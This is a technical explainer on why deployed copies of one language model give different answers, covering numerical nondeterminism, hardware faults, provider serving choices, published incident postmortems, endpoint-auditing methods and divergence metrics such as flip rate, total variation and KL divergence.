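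The paper's tests with random sampling suggest that the differences between set-ups in the AIME'24 result come from chance, not from some set-ups making the model better at maths. Yuan and colleagues ran AIME'24 on six set-ups in BF16 and averaged each set-up's accuracy over repeated runs. For the first model, the standard deviation of these averages across set-ups was 1.7 points with 16 runs each and 0.4 points with 64. A real advantage for one set-up would not shrink as more runs were averaged. They also found no clear pattern linking accuracy to GPU type, GPU count or batch size. The set-up seems to determine which of several nearly tied paths the model takes, and with only 30 problems, chance differences between those paths can look like differences in ability.

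Someone who tests the original model on one type of GPU and a compressed copy on another, with one greedy run each, could easily mistake this variation for damage from compression.

### How much the probabilities move

Comparing finished answers shows where a flip happened, but it doesn't show the smaller shifts that didn't cause one. Fu, Martínez and colleagues measured the token probabilities directly in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026). They tested four models of 8 to 12 billion weights on four chips, three from NVIDIA and one from Huawei. They ran each test question with other, randomly chosen questions in batches of 2 to 16, and repeated every configuration 50 times in BF16. They compared the runs only until one diverged, so that every probability followed the same text.

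For each of the ten most likely tokens at every step, they took the difference between its highest and lowest probability over the 50 runs. About 90% of these differences were below 0.01%, and around 1% were 5% or more. These figures make the effect look smaller than it is, because roughly 90% of the tokens had a probability below 0.1. The shifts were largest for tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8.

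The reason is the formula that turns logits into probabilities. If only two tokens are in contention and the first has probability p, a small change δ in the gap between their logits changes p by about p(1 − p)δ. With δ = 0.1, a probability of 50% moves by 2.5 points, while a probability of 99% moves by only 0.1 points. This explanation holds only if the logits vary by similar amounts whatever the token's probability, and Fu and colleagues found that they did.

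The shifts were also about the same size on all four chips, and in versions of Google's Gemma 3 model with 270 million to 12 billion weights. So if one model gives less repeatable answers than another, it's probably because it has more near-ties or writes longer answers, which fits the results from the reasoning models.

Two studies found opposite effects of batch size, but they measured different things. Fu and colleagues repeated runs on a single GPU and found that probabilities varied more in larger batches. Yuan and colleagues compared GPU types and counts at a fixed batch size and found that probabilities varied more when that batch size was smaller. Neither result supports a simple rule that large or small batches are safer.

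Fu and colleagues also argue that these shifts will noticeably affect text when a model samples its tokens. They are right for someone trying to reproduce one particular answer from a fixed seed, but the effect seems less important for someone interested in how a model usually behaves. If a token's probability moves between 50% and 52%, the random draw still contributes far more variation than the shift, unless the shifts consistently favour the same kind of answer, which nothing in the study suggests.

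### Hardware faults

Rounding differences occur on chips that are working properly. Sometimes, though, a chip gets a calculation wrong without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption.

Meta (2025) puts the rate in its data centres at about one fault per thousand devices, whereas the older kind of random bit flip, from causes such as cosmic rays, had fallen to about one per million. At Meta's rate, a service running on 10,000 chips would have around ten faulty chips. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collects figures showing that silent corruption caused 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions in training Meta's Llama 3, and that Google reported an event every week or two in training Gemini. These figures count faulty devices or disrupted training, not the share of answers that a fault changes, which would depend on what the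 fault does and how long it lasts.

The shortest-lived errors occur in the chip's computing circuits and leave no damage. According to *Concurrent Linguistic Error Detection (CLED)* (2024), running the same input again corrects such an error because the chip reloads the weights from memory.

An error in memory can last much longer. If a bit flips in a loaded weight, every later request uses the wrong weight until the program reloads the file. That could take minutes or months, depending on how often the operator restarts the program. Errors in cached text can also persist. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) found that a flipped bit in a shared cache kept affecting requests for as long as the server kept the cached block.

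Data-centre GPUs have memory that automatically corrects any single flipped bit and detects double flips, but detection only helps if somebody acts on it. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers two and a half years of records from a system with 1,168 of these GPUs. One memory error in that system persisted for 17 days because no monitoring triggered a reset.

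The effect of a flipped bit depends heavily on which bit flips. In a BF16 weight of 0.04, flipping the last digit bit changes the value by less than 1%, while flipping the top exponent bit turns it into a number with 38 digits. *RangeGuard* (2026) reports that in tests on two Llama models and an image model, random flips in the sign and digit bits hardly affected accuracy until about one bit in 100,000 was wrong, but a single flip in an exponent could wreck a model. A wrecked model is easy to spot, but a flip that leaves the model working slightly differently could go unnoticed for much longer.

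*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) points out that error-correcting memory offers little help against a defective chip, because the mistake arises during the calculation. Such a chip may also be wrong only some of the time. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes a processor at Meta that gave wrong answers for particular data values, consistently enough that engineers could reproduce the fault with a 60-line program. Other faults depend on temperature or voltage, or appear only after months of use. One of Meta's testing systems covers all its machines in days, but another takes 45 to 60 days, so a bad chip could easily stay in service for weeks.

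Simple checks on the output would miss most of these errors. Tung and colleagues, from NVIDIA and Duke University, simulated permanent faults in a data-centre GPU running 63 small test programs. Only 1.01% of the corrupted values were infinities or "not a number" codes, which software can easily catch. About half were zeros, and the remaining 48% were ordinary-looking wrong numbers. Meta warns that corrupted results can get past privacy and integrity policies, but gives no example involving a language model.

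### What stays with a machine

Whether a difference lasts depends on its cause:

| Cause | Does it vary between runs on one machine? | How long does a given effect last? |
|---|---|---|
| Other requests in the batch, or text already in the cache | Yes, on a busy server | Usually one request |
| GPU type and count, software version, number format | No | Until the operator changes them |
| A passing error inside a chip | Yes | One run, unless the result stays in a cache |
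| A flipped bit in the loaded weights | No | Until the program reloads the weights |
| A defective chip | Sometimes, with temperature, voltage or the data | Until somebody finds it and removes it |

The first two rows can be hard to tell apart from outside. A private computer that handles one request at a time, with the cache in the same state, should give the same answer to the same prompt every time. A second computer with a different GPU may be just as consistent but give a different answer. So if a model is almost evenly balanced between refusing a harmful request and answering it, one machine could refuse every time and the other could answer every time. There is no sign that either machine would refuse more often across many such requests, but Yuan and colleagues tested maths and programming, Fu and colleagues used general-knowledge questions, and neither study measured refusals.

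Copying the original weight file does not copy these effects, just as it does not copy a server's settings. A flipped bit would carry over to a new copy only if somebody saved the damaged weights from memory.

Training is an exception, because it can carry the effects of rounding into the weights. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and the training program adjusts the weights according to how good the answers were. These two steps often use different software, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-weight model on maths problems in this way. When the lab ignored the mismatch, the model's performance collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the lab corrected for the mismatch statistically, and also when it made the two steps match bit for bit. The lab describes only one run of each kind, and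 a model trained like this is no longer a copy in the sense used here. But tiny numerical differences did build up in this case, because each round of training started from weights that the previous round had changed.

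## How services running the same model come to differ

Many people use a model through a hosted service, and the company behind the service, called the provider, decides how the model runs. A popular open model can have many providers. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), Li, He and colleagues counted 23 for DeepSeek-V3.1 in late 2025. Engineers call one provider's version of one model an endpoint.

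### What a provider chooses

Some of a provider's choices change the answers, while others mostly change speed or cost:

| Choice | What it can change |
|---|---|
| Number format for the weights, activations and cache | The answers, through rounding, as well as speed and cost |
| Chips and numerical routines | Speed, and usually only the last digits of the logits, though a faulty routine can do much more |
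| Chat template: the rules that turn a conversation into one text for the model to read | The answers |
| System prompt: instructions the provider adds ahead of the user's text | The answers |
| Sampling defaults, such as temperature | How often each possible answer comes up |
| Context limit: the longest text the endpoint accepts | Whether a long request works at all |
| Tool-call parser: code that finds, in the model's text, its requests to run other programs | Whether an action happens, even if the model asked for it correctly |
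| Number of machines and their location | Mostly speed |
| Price | Nothing in the answers |

The program divides the logits by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. In the toy example, the customer-service model looks up the order 63.7% of the time at temperature 1 and 87% of the time at temperature 0.5, with the same weights.

Price is a poor clue to any of this. In Li and colleagues' sample, providers mostly charged close to the developer's own price for popular models, but speed and context length varied much more. (The data came from AI Ping, a service that routes requests between providers and employs several members of the team.)

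A mistake in the chat template can make a model perform much worse. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post on the blog of vLLM, a widely used serving program, describes an attempt to run Moonshot's Kimi K2 with the published weights. On a set of 4,000 test requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 successful tool calls, while the first attempt with vLLM produced 218.

All three causes were outside the weights. Kimi's template should end each prompt with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. vLLM dropped the setting that adds this marker because, as a security precaution, it passes on only settings that the template code names explicitly. Without the marker, the model often continued the conversation as plain text. vLLM also converted empty messages into a small data structure, which the template then printed into the prompt as code. Finally, the parser discarded tool calls whose names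 differed slightly from the exact format it required.

Moonshot corrected the template, and successful calls rose to 1,007. But 318 calls still failed, some because the model called tools that weren't listed in the request. Moonshot's own service prevents this by restricting which tokens the model can choose, and vLLM had no equivalent. Developers publish the template alongside the weights, so a fault in it, unlike a fault in most server settings, reaches everyone who downloads the model and remains until they update.

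### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

Differences also arise within a single company. Anthropic serves its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all three. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping bugs and says the company never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

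The first bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens. It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change to how Anthropic spread work between servers then raised the share, which peaked at 16% on 31 August. Amazon's Bedrock service had a much lower peak of 0.18%, and the share on Google's Vertex AI stayed below 0.0004%.

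These percentages understate what some people experienced. The routing was "sticky", so after one request went to a wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. The fault could therefore persist for one user while a colleague with the same subscription noticed nothing.

The second bug came from a wrong setting introduced on the TPU servers on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should hardly ever appear, so some English answers contained stray Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

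The third bug involved the step that selects candidate tokens. Claude's servers sample only from the most probable tokens, typically those that together make up 99% or 99.9% of the probability. To find them quickly, the TPU servers used an approximate search that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens. A fault in Google's compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the search drop the most likely token.

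This is much more serious than ordinary rounding error because it can change the decision even without a near-tie. If the search had dropped the top token in the customer-service example, the model would never have looked up the order and would have escalated the case about 56% of the time.

Rounding played a part in the bug's history. The model computed probabilities in BF16, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to run faster, so different operations could rank different tokens first. Anthropic had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024. Its engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, and its removal exposed the fault in the approximate search. Whether the fault appeared depended on batch size, which operations ran before and after the search, and whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could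 fail once and then work.

Five weeks after the first bug began, Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed only two of the three bugs. The bugs had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Standard test suites can therefore miss differences in how two copies behave.

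Anthropic corrected the routing, reversed the faulty TPU changes and switched to an exact search, which was slightly less efficient. It also added a check for unexpected characters and began running quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use, where routing errors show up.

### The April 2026 complaints had another cause

In spring 2026 users again complained that Claude had got worse, this time mainly in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in its products. The servers running the model were working properly, and customers who used the API directly were unaffected.

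On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "effort" setting, which controls how long the model reasons, to make it respond faster. On 26 March it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so the model kept losing the reasoning behind what it was doing. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

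In 2026 the copies of the model had not changed, but they were receiving different instructions, a different effort setting or an incomplete history. The complaints were scattered and had no obvious pattern, much like those in the 2025 incident. Testing whether copies differ requires sending them identical input through the same interface. Comparing two apps can't show whether the copies behind them differ.

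### A statistical test for endpoints

When a provider publishes no postmortem, outsiders can judge an endpoint only by the text it returns. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applies a standard statistical method, the two-sample test. The tester collects answers from the original weights and from the endpoint, using the same prompts and settings, and checks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

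Suppose a tester sends one prompt 100 times each to the original weights and the endpoint, and every answer is either A or B. The original weights give A 60 times and the endpoint gives it 45 times. To check whether chance could explain the gap, the tester pools all 200 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 100, and repeats the split thousands of times. About 5% of the splits produce a gap of 15 or more. This suggests a real difference, but a tester who accepts a false alarm rate of at most 1% would pass the endpoint.

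If the tester collects 400 answers from each and the shares remain 60% and 45%, only about three random deals in 100,000 would produce a gap that large, so the endpoint fails. Collecting more answers reduces sampling noise but doesn't shrink a persistent difference.

Real answers rarely repeat word for word, so Gao and colleagues compare them position by position and count the matches. They add the average match between two answers from the original to the average match between two from the endpoint, then subtract twice the average match between an answer from the original and one from the endpoint. In the example, these averages are 52%, 50.5% and 49%, so the result is 0.52 + 0.505 − 2 × 0.49 = 0.045. If the endpoint gave A as often as the original did, the result would be zero apart from noise.

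In trials with known changes, such as 4-bit and 8-bit quantization, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% with 25 prompts and about ten answers per prompt. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies, all serving Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The researchers counted an endpoint as different only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit original. The eleven that did were all four of Perplexity's endpoints, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate.

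One of Perplexity's endpoints differed from the original Llama model about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The endpoint's answers were also unusually uniform. When asked to continue a passage about a book, it gave the same publisher and year in all three published samples, while the original model's answers varied. Altered weights or a lower temperature could equally explain this uniformity.

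A pass doesn't prove that the provider left the model alone, either. Together had disclosed that it used quantization, and all its endpoints passed. (Liang is a co-founder of Together, which the paper discloses.)

### Later audits, and the trouble with hidden prompts

Gao and colleagues' test can react to anything that changes a model's output, even if the weights are the same. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared five small models with and without a system prompt, keeping the weights fixed. The prompts were a single space, a one-line instruction and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. The test wrongly indicated a different model in 10 of the 15 cases, including three of the five where the prompt was a single space. Some of the 11 endpoints flagged in 2024 may therefore have been running the right weights with a slightly different prompt.

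Wang and colleagues checked 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, by comparing the number of prompt tokens the provider reported with the number the official template should produce. The counts differed for 44% of the endpoints. The problem is smaller than that figure suggests, since only nine endpoints consistently added tokens, and five of those added just one.

Their own test offers a model several equivalent tools, such as three ways of creating a calendar entry, and records which it picks. The test gave one false alarm in the 15 cases. It flagged two of nine OpenRouter endpoints as different from the original, while Gao and colleagues' test flagged eight. Nobody outside the companies running those endpoints knows what they were running, so these results can't show which test was right.

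Tests detect quantization only some of the time. In Wang and colleagues' trials, 8-bit versions of two models passed every test. The 4-bit versions failed both text-based tests, but one passed the tool test. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) likewise found that whether an auditor can spot a 4-bit copy depends on the model and the questions.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) assume in *API-TAIL* that honest endpoints differ. Their test measures how unlikely each answer would be under the claimed model, adjusts for one overall temperature, and counts the answers that still look odd. It flags an endpoint only if it gives more of these answers than the original weights do under any of 16 to 19 ordinary configurations. The test is meant to catch providers that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model, which is fraud and not a difference between copies, but it also required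 a survey of what honest providers do.

Among 36 endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B, eight used 4-bit floating-point weights, six ignored the temperature the user asked for, and two added their own system prompt. Some did more than one of these. For each of the other 26, the test raised an alarm in at most 6.9% of simulated audits, so most endpoints were consistent with the advertised model, within the range of settings that providers commonly use.

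Even the developer's official endpoint for the Qwen model appeared to apply a penalty that discourages the model from reusing tokens. When Mei and colleagues left such penalties out of the allowed configurations, their test flagged the developer's endpoint in 26.9% of audits. Whether an endpoint differs from "the original" therefore depends partly on whether that means the published weights with default settings or the service the developer sells.

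### How Moonshot checks other companies' endpoints

Moonshot AI began testing other companies' services that run its Kimi models after users complained about unreliable tool calls. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each vendor and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service. An F1 score measures how well the two services agree on when to call a tool. It combines the share of the vendor's calls that Moonshot's service also made with the share of Moonshot's calls that the vendor also made.

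Results from Moonshot's own service vary between runs because the model samples its tokens. Agreement between repeated runs of Kimi K2 Thinking averaged only 76%, with a low of 75.81%, so 76% is about the most agreement one could expect from a vendor. Moonshot set the pass mark at 73%. In November 2025, NovitaAI scored 72.2% and Chutes 68.1%. For another version, K2-0905, the official service averaged 84% and the pass mark was 80%, but Groq scored 69.5% and Nebius 50.6%. NovitaAI missed by only 0.8 points, so its failure could depend on where Moonshot set the pass mark, but Nebius missed by too much for that to explain its result.

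The second score is the share of tool calls in a valid format. Moonshot's service got 100% on K2-0905, while four vendors (Volc, Baseten, AtlasCloud and Together) scored between 72.0% and 72.9%. Each made roughly 1,300 calls, so chance would typically move a score by about 1.3 points. Noise could easily explain the differences among the four vendors, but their gap of about 27 points from Moonshot is far too large for that.

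Moonshot also tested two open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, which scored 76.0% and 73.1%. The four vendors probably used standard software without Moonshot's restriction on which tokens the model can choose, so a gap in one popular program may have caused nearly the same fault at several companies. By contrast, the calls on Groq were all valid, but the model too often made a call when it shouldn't have or failed to make one when it should have.

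Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader set of checks, released with the later Kimi K2.6. Moonshot had found that many odd benchmark scores came from wrong sampling settings, so its own service now enforces the right ones in thinking mode. The new checks include long maths problems, which can reveal cache faults and quantization damage that short tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on 16 GPUs. Moonshot competes with the vendors it grades, but it has published the scripts and half of the tool-call test set, so a vendor can dispute a result.

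### How long the differences last, and who can see them

Anthropic's two postmortems give unusually exact dates:

| Cause | Began | Fixed | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September | 30 days, longer on some platforms |
| Wrong setting on TPU servers | 25 August 2025 | 28 August to 2 September, depending on the model | 3 to 8 days |
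| Faulty token search | 25 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 10 to 18 days |
| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |

These differences lasted from days to about a month, far longer than run-to-run noise but not nearly as long as a weight file can last. In these cases, many users complained and the company investigated. A hidden prompt or a 4-bit format that draws no complaints could stay in place for as long as the provider offers the endpoint.

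A provider can see its own settings but, as Anthropic's experience shows, may not know how they affect the answers. Outsiders can check a service that runs an open model by running the weights themselves and comparing the answers. They can't do this with a closed model, but they can compare the developer's service with a reseller's, or today's answers with last month's.

According to InfoQ (2026), during the 2026 complaints a user named Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the model had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic confirmed some but not all of her findings in its postmortem.

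Few users keep records on that scale, and someone who sees one answer at a time cannot tell a fault from an unlucky sample. Some services also return token log probabilities, which make monitoring much cheaper. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly requested a single token and averaged its log probability to remove run-to-run noise. The method could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. They add that changes to hosted models go largely unmonitored.

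## Measuring how far a copy has moved from its original

Someone who has both the original weights and a compressed copy usually checks the copy by giving both models the same test and comparing their scores. But two models with the same score can get different questions right. If each gets 60 questions right out of 100, they may have all 60 in common or as few as 20. More generally, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Illusion of Equivalency* that when both models have accuracy α, the share of questions that both get right can lie anywhere between 2α − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and α.

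### Equal scores, different answers

Real copies overlap with their originals far more than this minimum, but not completely. Dutta and colleagues compressed five chat models of 6 to 70 billion weights with up to six quantization schemes each. They compared every copy with its 16-bit original on seven sets of short-answer questions. Accuracy usually changed by less than two percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

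These are their results for Llama 2 13B on MMLU, a large set of four-option questions on academic and professional subjects. The original got 53.5% right.

| Scheme | Change in accuracy (points) | Answers that went from right to wrong or wrong to right | All changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 8-bit | +0.07 | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | −0.10 | 3.4% | 5.3% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | −0.15 | 6.4% | 10.1% |
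| GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.14 | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | −1.31 | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | −1.34 | 8.7% | 13.0% |

Dutta and colleagues count only changes between right and wrong as flips. The last column also counts changes from one wrong answer to another, to match the wider meaning of "flip" in the rest of this section. The number of bits does not reliably predict how many answers change. SmoothQuant, which rounds activations as well as weights, changed more answers at 8 bits than GPTQ or AWQ did at 4.

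Gains and losses nearly cancel because wrong answers change more often than right ones. This offsets the fact that any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right. Wrong answers change more often because models choose them by smaller margins. When the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 was right, its chosen option led the runner-up by 0.76 in probability on average, compared with 0.43 when it was wrong. Compressing it to 4 bits with the bitsandbytes library changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

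The original answered 63% of the questions correctly. The copy gave wrong answers to some of these, which made up about 3.2% of all questions. It also changed the original's wrong answers on about 4.9% of all questions, and half of the new answers were correct, presumably because the correct option was often the runner-up. The copy therefore gained about 2.4%, and its accuracy was only 0.8 points lower than the original's.

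Answers flipped more often on questions that need a long worked solution. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the 4-bit copy of the same chat model scored 44.2% against the original's 43.3%, but 18.3% of the answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Some of those flips may be run-to-run noise.

It is less clear whether the flips made the models worse. Dutta and colleagues also tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations, with GPT-4 marking the replies out of ten. The 70B model's score fell from 7.43 to between 6.80 and 7.23, depending on the scheme. But the 13B model's score rose from 6.52 to 6.86 under SmoothQuant, the scheme that had changed the most MMLU answers. Dutta and colleagues attribute gains like this to noise in the marking, and the same noise could explain part of the losses. They describe flips as only a warning that behaviour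 has changed, and this evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

### Flip rate, total variation and KL divergence

A test question gives only one decision to compare. Researchers get far more out of the same text by comparing the two models at every token. They feed both models an identical passage, a procedure called teacher forcing, so that each predicts the next token from the same beginning. Let pₜ(v) be the original's probability for token v at position t, and qₜ(v) the copy's. Over T positions, the three common measures are:

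- flip rate = (1/T) Σₜ [1 if the top tokens of pₜ and qₜ differ, otherwise 0]
- total variation = (1/T) Σₜ ½ Σᵥ |pₜ(v) − qₜ(v)|
- KL divergence = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) ln(pₜ(v)/qₜ(v))

In the customer-service model from the first section, lowering the top logit by 0.1 changed the probabilities from 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9% to 61.4%, 21.5%, 15.1% and 2.0%. The top token is the same, so there is no flip. The total variation is 0.023, because 2.3 percentage points of probability moved from the first option to the others. The KL divergence is 0.0012.

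If rounding lowers the logit by 0.2 instead, total variation doubles to 0.047, but KL roughly quadruples to 0.0047 because, for small changes, it grows with the square of the shift.

Total variation is the easiest of the three to interpret. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. KL has no upper limit, and a single token can dominate it if the copy gives that token almost no probability and the original does not.

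The flip rate can miss changes altogether. Qamar and colleagues tested two small models that answered "true" to every question in a reading test. Both scored 62.2% at every compression level down to 2 bits, with no flips, because neither model was ever close to answering "false". Even together, accuracy and flip rate can be a poor guide to the size of the shift. In the same study, two 4-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.1% and 77.2% on a test of physical common sense, with 2.7% and 4.1% of answers flipped, but the second had about four times the total variation of the first (0.215 against 0.052).

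### How many decisions a divergence changes

Published comparisons of compressed models often give a KL figure, which readers will want to relate to the number of changed decisions. Felicio measured all three quantities on 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion weights. The nine kinds of alteration included round-to-nearest, GPTQ, AWQ, pruning, cache quantization, layer removal and random noise added to the weights. The texts were maths solutions, answers to exam questions, encyclopedia prose and a partly Portuguese mixture.

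Total variation converted into flips almost one for one. The number of flips per unit of total variation had a median of 1.05, and 95% of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29. A copy with a total variation of 0.03 therefore changes about 3% of its top tokens. (This doesn't apply to Qamar and colleagues' figures, which compare total variation at one position per question with flips in the chosen answer.)

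A simple case shows why the ratio is near one. Suppose that only two tokens have a meaningful probability at each position, and that the gaps between their logits are evenly spread, with a share ρ of positions per unit of gap. The copy shifts every gap by a small amount δ, up as often as down. A decision flips only where the gap was smaller than δ and the shift favoured the runner-up, so the flip rate is ρδ/2. The shift also changes the top token's probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. Averaged over all positions, the size of this change is also ρδ/2, because the integral of p(1 − p) over gaps from zero upwards is exactly one half.

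Real text differs from this case in two ways that roughly cancel. Near-ties are more common than they would be under an even spread, which adds flips. Tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which adds total variation.

The ratio isn't guaranteed. Felicio proves only that a decision can't flip unless the total variation at that position is at least half of the top token's lead. In the customer-service model, the top token leads by 43.5 points, so a copy would have to move at least 21.8% of the probability to change the decision. That rule would allow several times more flips than the compressed copies showed. The near-perfect match has only been observed, so a new compression method could break it.

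KL is harder to convert into flips. For one model on one kind of text, flips grew roughly as the square root of KL, as expected from the customer-service example. The nine kinds of alteration followed nearly the same curve. The square-root rule starts to underestimate flips above a KL of about 0.25, and it fails at 2 bits per weight, where nearly every decision flips.

The factor in front of the square root varies widely, from 0.130 to 0.565 across 54 combinations of model and text. A copy with a reported KL of 0.04, whose square root is 0.2, could therefore change anywhere from 0.2 × 0.130 = 2.6% to 0.2 × 0.565 = 11.3% of tokens. A KL of 0.04 is on the low side for a 4-bit copy, since simple rounding to 4 bits gave a median of 0.108.

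Most of this variation arises because KL is an average over tokens. Suppose every token in one text has a KL of 0.04, while in another text one token in ten has a KL of 0.4 and the rest have none. Both texts average 0.04. But if the flip rate at each token is proportional to the square root of its KL, the average root is 0.2 for the first text and only 0.063 for the second, so tokens in the second should flip less than a third as often. Maths solutions resemble the second text because most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence.

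A reader who compares KL figures from two reports can pick the wrong copy if the reports used different models and texts. Felicio compared all pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. When both copies came from the same model and were tested on the same text, the one with the lower KL had more flips in 0.2% of cases. When the models and texts differed, the copy with the lower KL had more flips in 10.8% of cases, while the copy with the lower total variation had more flips in 1.3%.

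The study also tested its rules on new material, with predictions registered in advance. On Python code, the ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models, but three predictions about KL each failed for at least half of them. Results were more mixed for three further models. Of 38 copies that were released files or ran on real compressed-model software, 37 stayed within the original range, but one model's typical ratio on code fell to 0.91.

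Most of the 802 copies were simulations, in which the weights held rounded values but the arithmetic ran at 16 bits. FP8 remains untested because 10 of the 12 runs produced invalid numbers.

### From changed tokens to changed answers

As with run-to-run noise, even rare flips are likely to change a long answer. If a copy flips 2% of its tokens independently, a 200-token answer stays unchanged with probability 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. The flip rate measured under teacher forcing can be used here because both models are given the same text until the first flip. After that, they continue different texts, and the flip rate no longer describes the difference between them.

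However, flips cluster rather than occurring independently, because some stretches of text have many near-ties and others have almost none. Felicio found evidence of this in speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by having a faster one draft several tokens for it to check. A calculation that treated each round of drafting as independent was wrong in the same direction for all 43 pairs of models, and using the actual sequence of agreements removed the error.

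When flips cluster, more answers have none. A 2% flip rate means an average of four flips per 200-token answer. If flips always came in bursts of four, there would be one burst per answer on average, and about 37% of answers would have none. The true figure for a given copy depends on the text, and measuring it requires both models to write complete answers.

Many changed answers still mean the same thing. Qwen3-235B's two answers about where Richard Feynman was born, for example, were both right. Code can vary even more, since programs with different variable names or a different structure can do the same job.

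And a change can be for the better. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, split a change in score into the number of answers that switch between right and wrong and the share f of those that are improvements:

change in score = (number of switched answers / number of questions) × (2f − 1)

If 100 of 1,000 answers switch, 45 from wrong to right and 55 from right to wrong, the score falls by one percentage point. If 50 switch in each direction, the score doesn't change.

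They tested 28 compressed versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Mistral's Devstral-Small-2 on tasks that included programming, maths and tool use. KL was good at predicting how many answers switched, but poor at predicting whether they switched to right or wrong. Across all the versions, those with higher KL tended to have lower scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). Among the versions closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, and neither differed reliably from zero.

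Part of that drop is unsurprising. When the real differences between versions are small, chance in the benchmark scores can hide them, and each of these groups had only 16 or 17 versions. The paper also chose its cut-off for "close" partly by looking for the point where the correlation disappeared. It repeated the analysis with every version that kept at least 99% of the original's score, however, and got −0.07 and −0.23. All this makes KL useful for rejecting a badly damaged file and much less useful for choosing between two good ones. (The researchers work at ByteShape, which publishes compressed models of its own, including one in the study.)

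Felicio gives a more extreme example, in which two pruned copies of Google's Gemma-3-4B had the same KL of 0.10 on maths problems and nearly the same flip rate. The copy pruned by magnitude lost 33.3 points of accuracy, while the one pruned with Wanda gained 4.8. Finding out how any particular behaviour has changed, including refusal, requires testing that behaviour directly.

### Separating copies from noise

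Tokens can flip even without compression. When Felicio ran one original model with two different sets of numerical routines, about 0.2% of 1,024 tokens flipped. This figure is rough because it represents only about two tokens, but a copy's flip rate of 2% would still be well above it, while 0.3% might not be. Measurements of a copy should therefore include a comparison of the original with itself, on the same hardware and software where possible.

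A larger source of noise in test scores is which tasks happen to be in the test. Splitting the variance of the scores into between-copy and within-copy parts separates lasting differences from chance.

Suppose many copies have true success rates that average 70%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If a random copy attempts one random task, scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, the variance of the score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Differences between copies contribute 0.02² = 0.0004, or about 0.2% of the total, so a single result gives almost no information about which copy produced it.

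Averaging over more tasks shrinks the within-copy part and leaves the between-copy part alone:

| Tasks per copy | Within-copy variance | Between-copy variance | Between-copy share |
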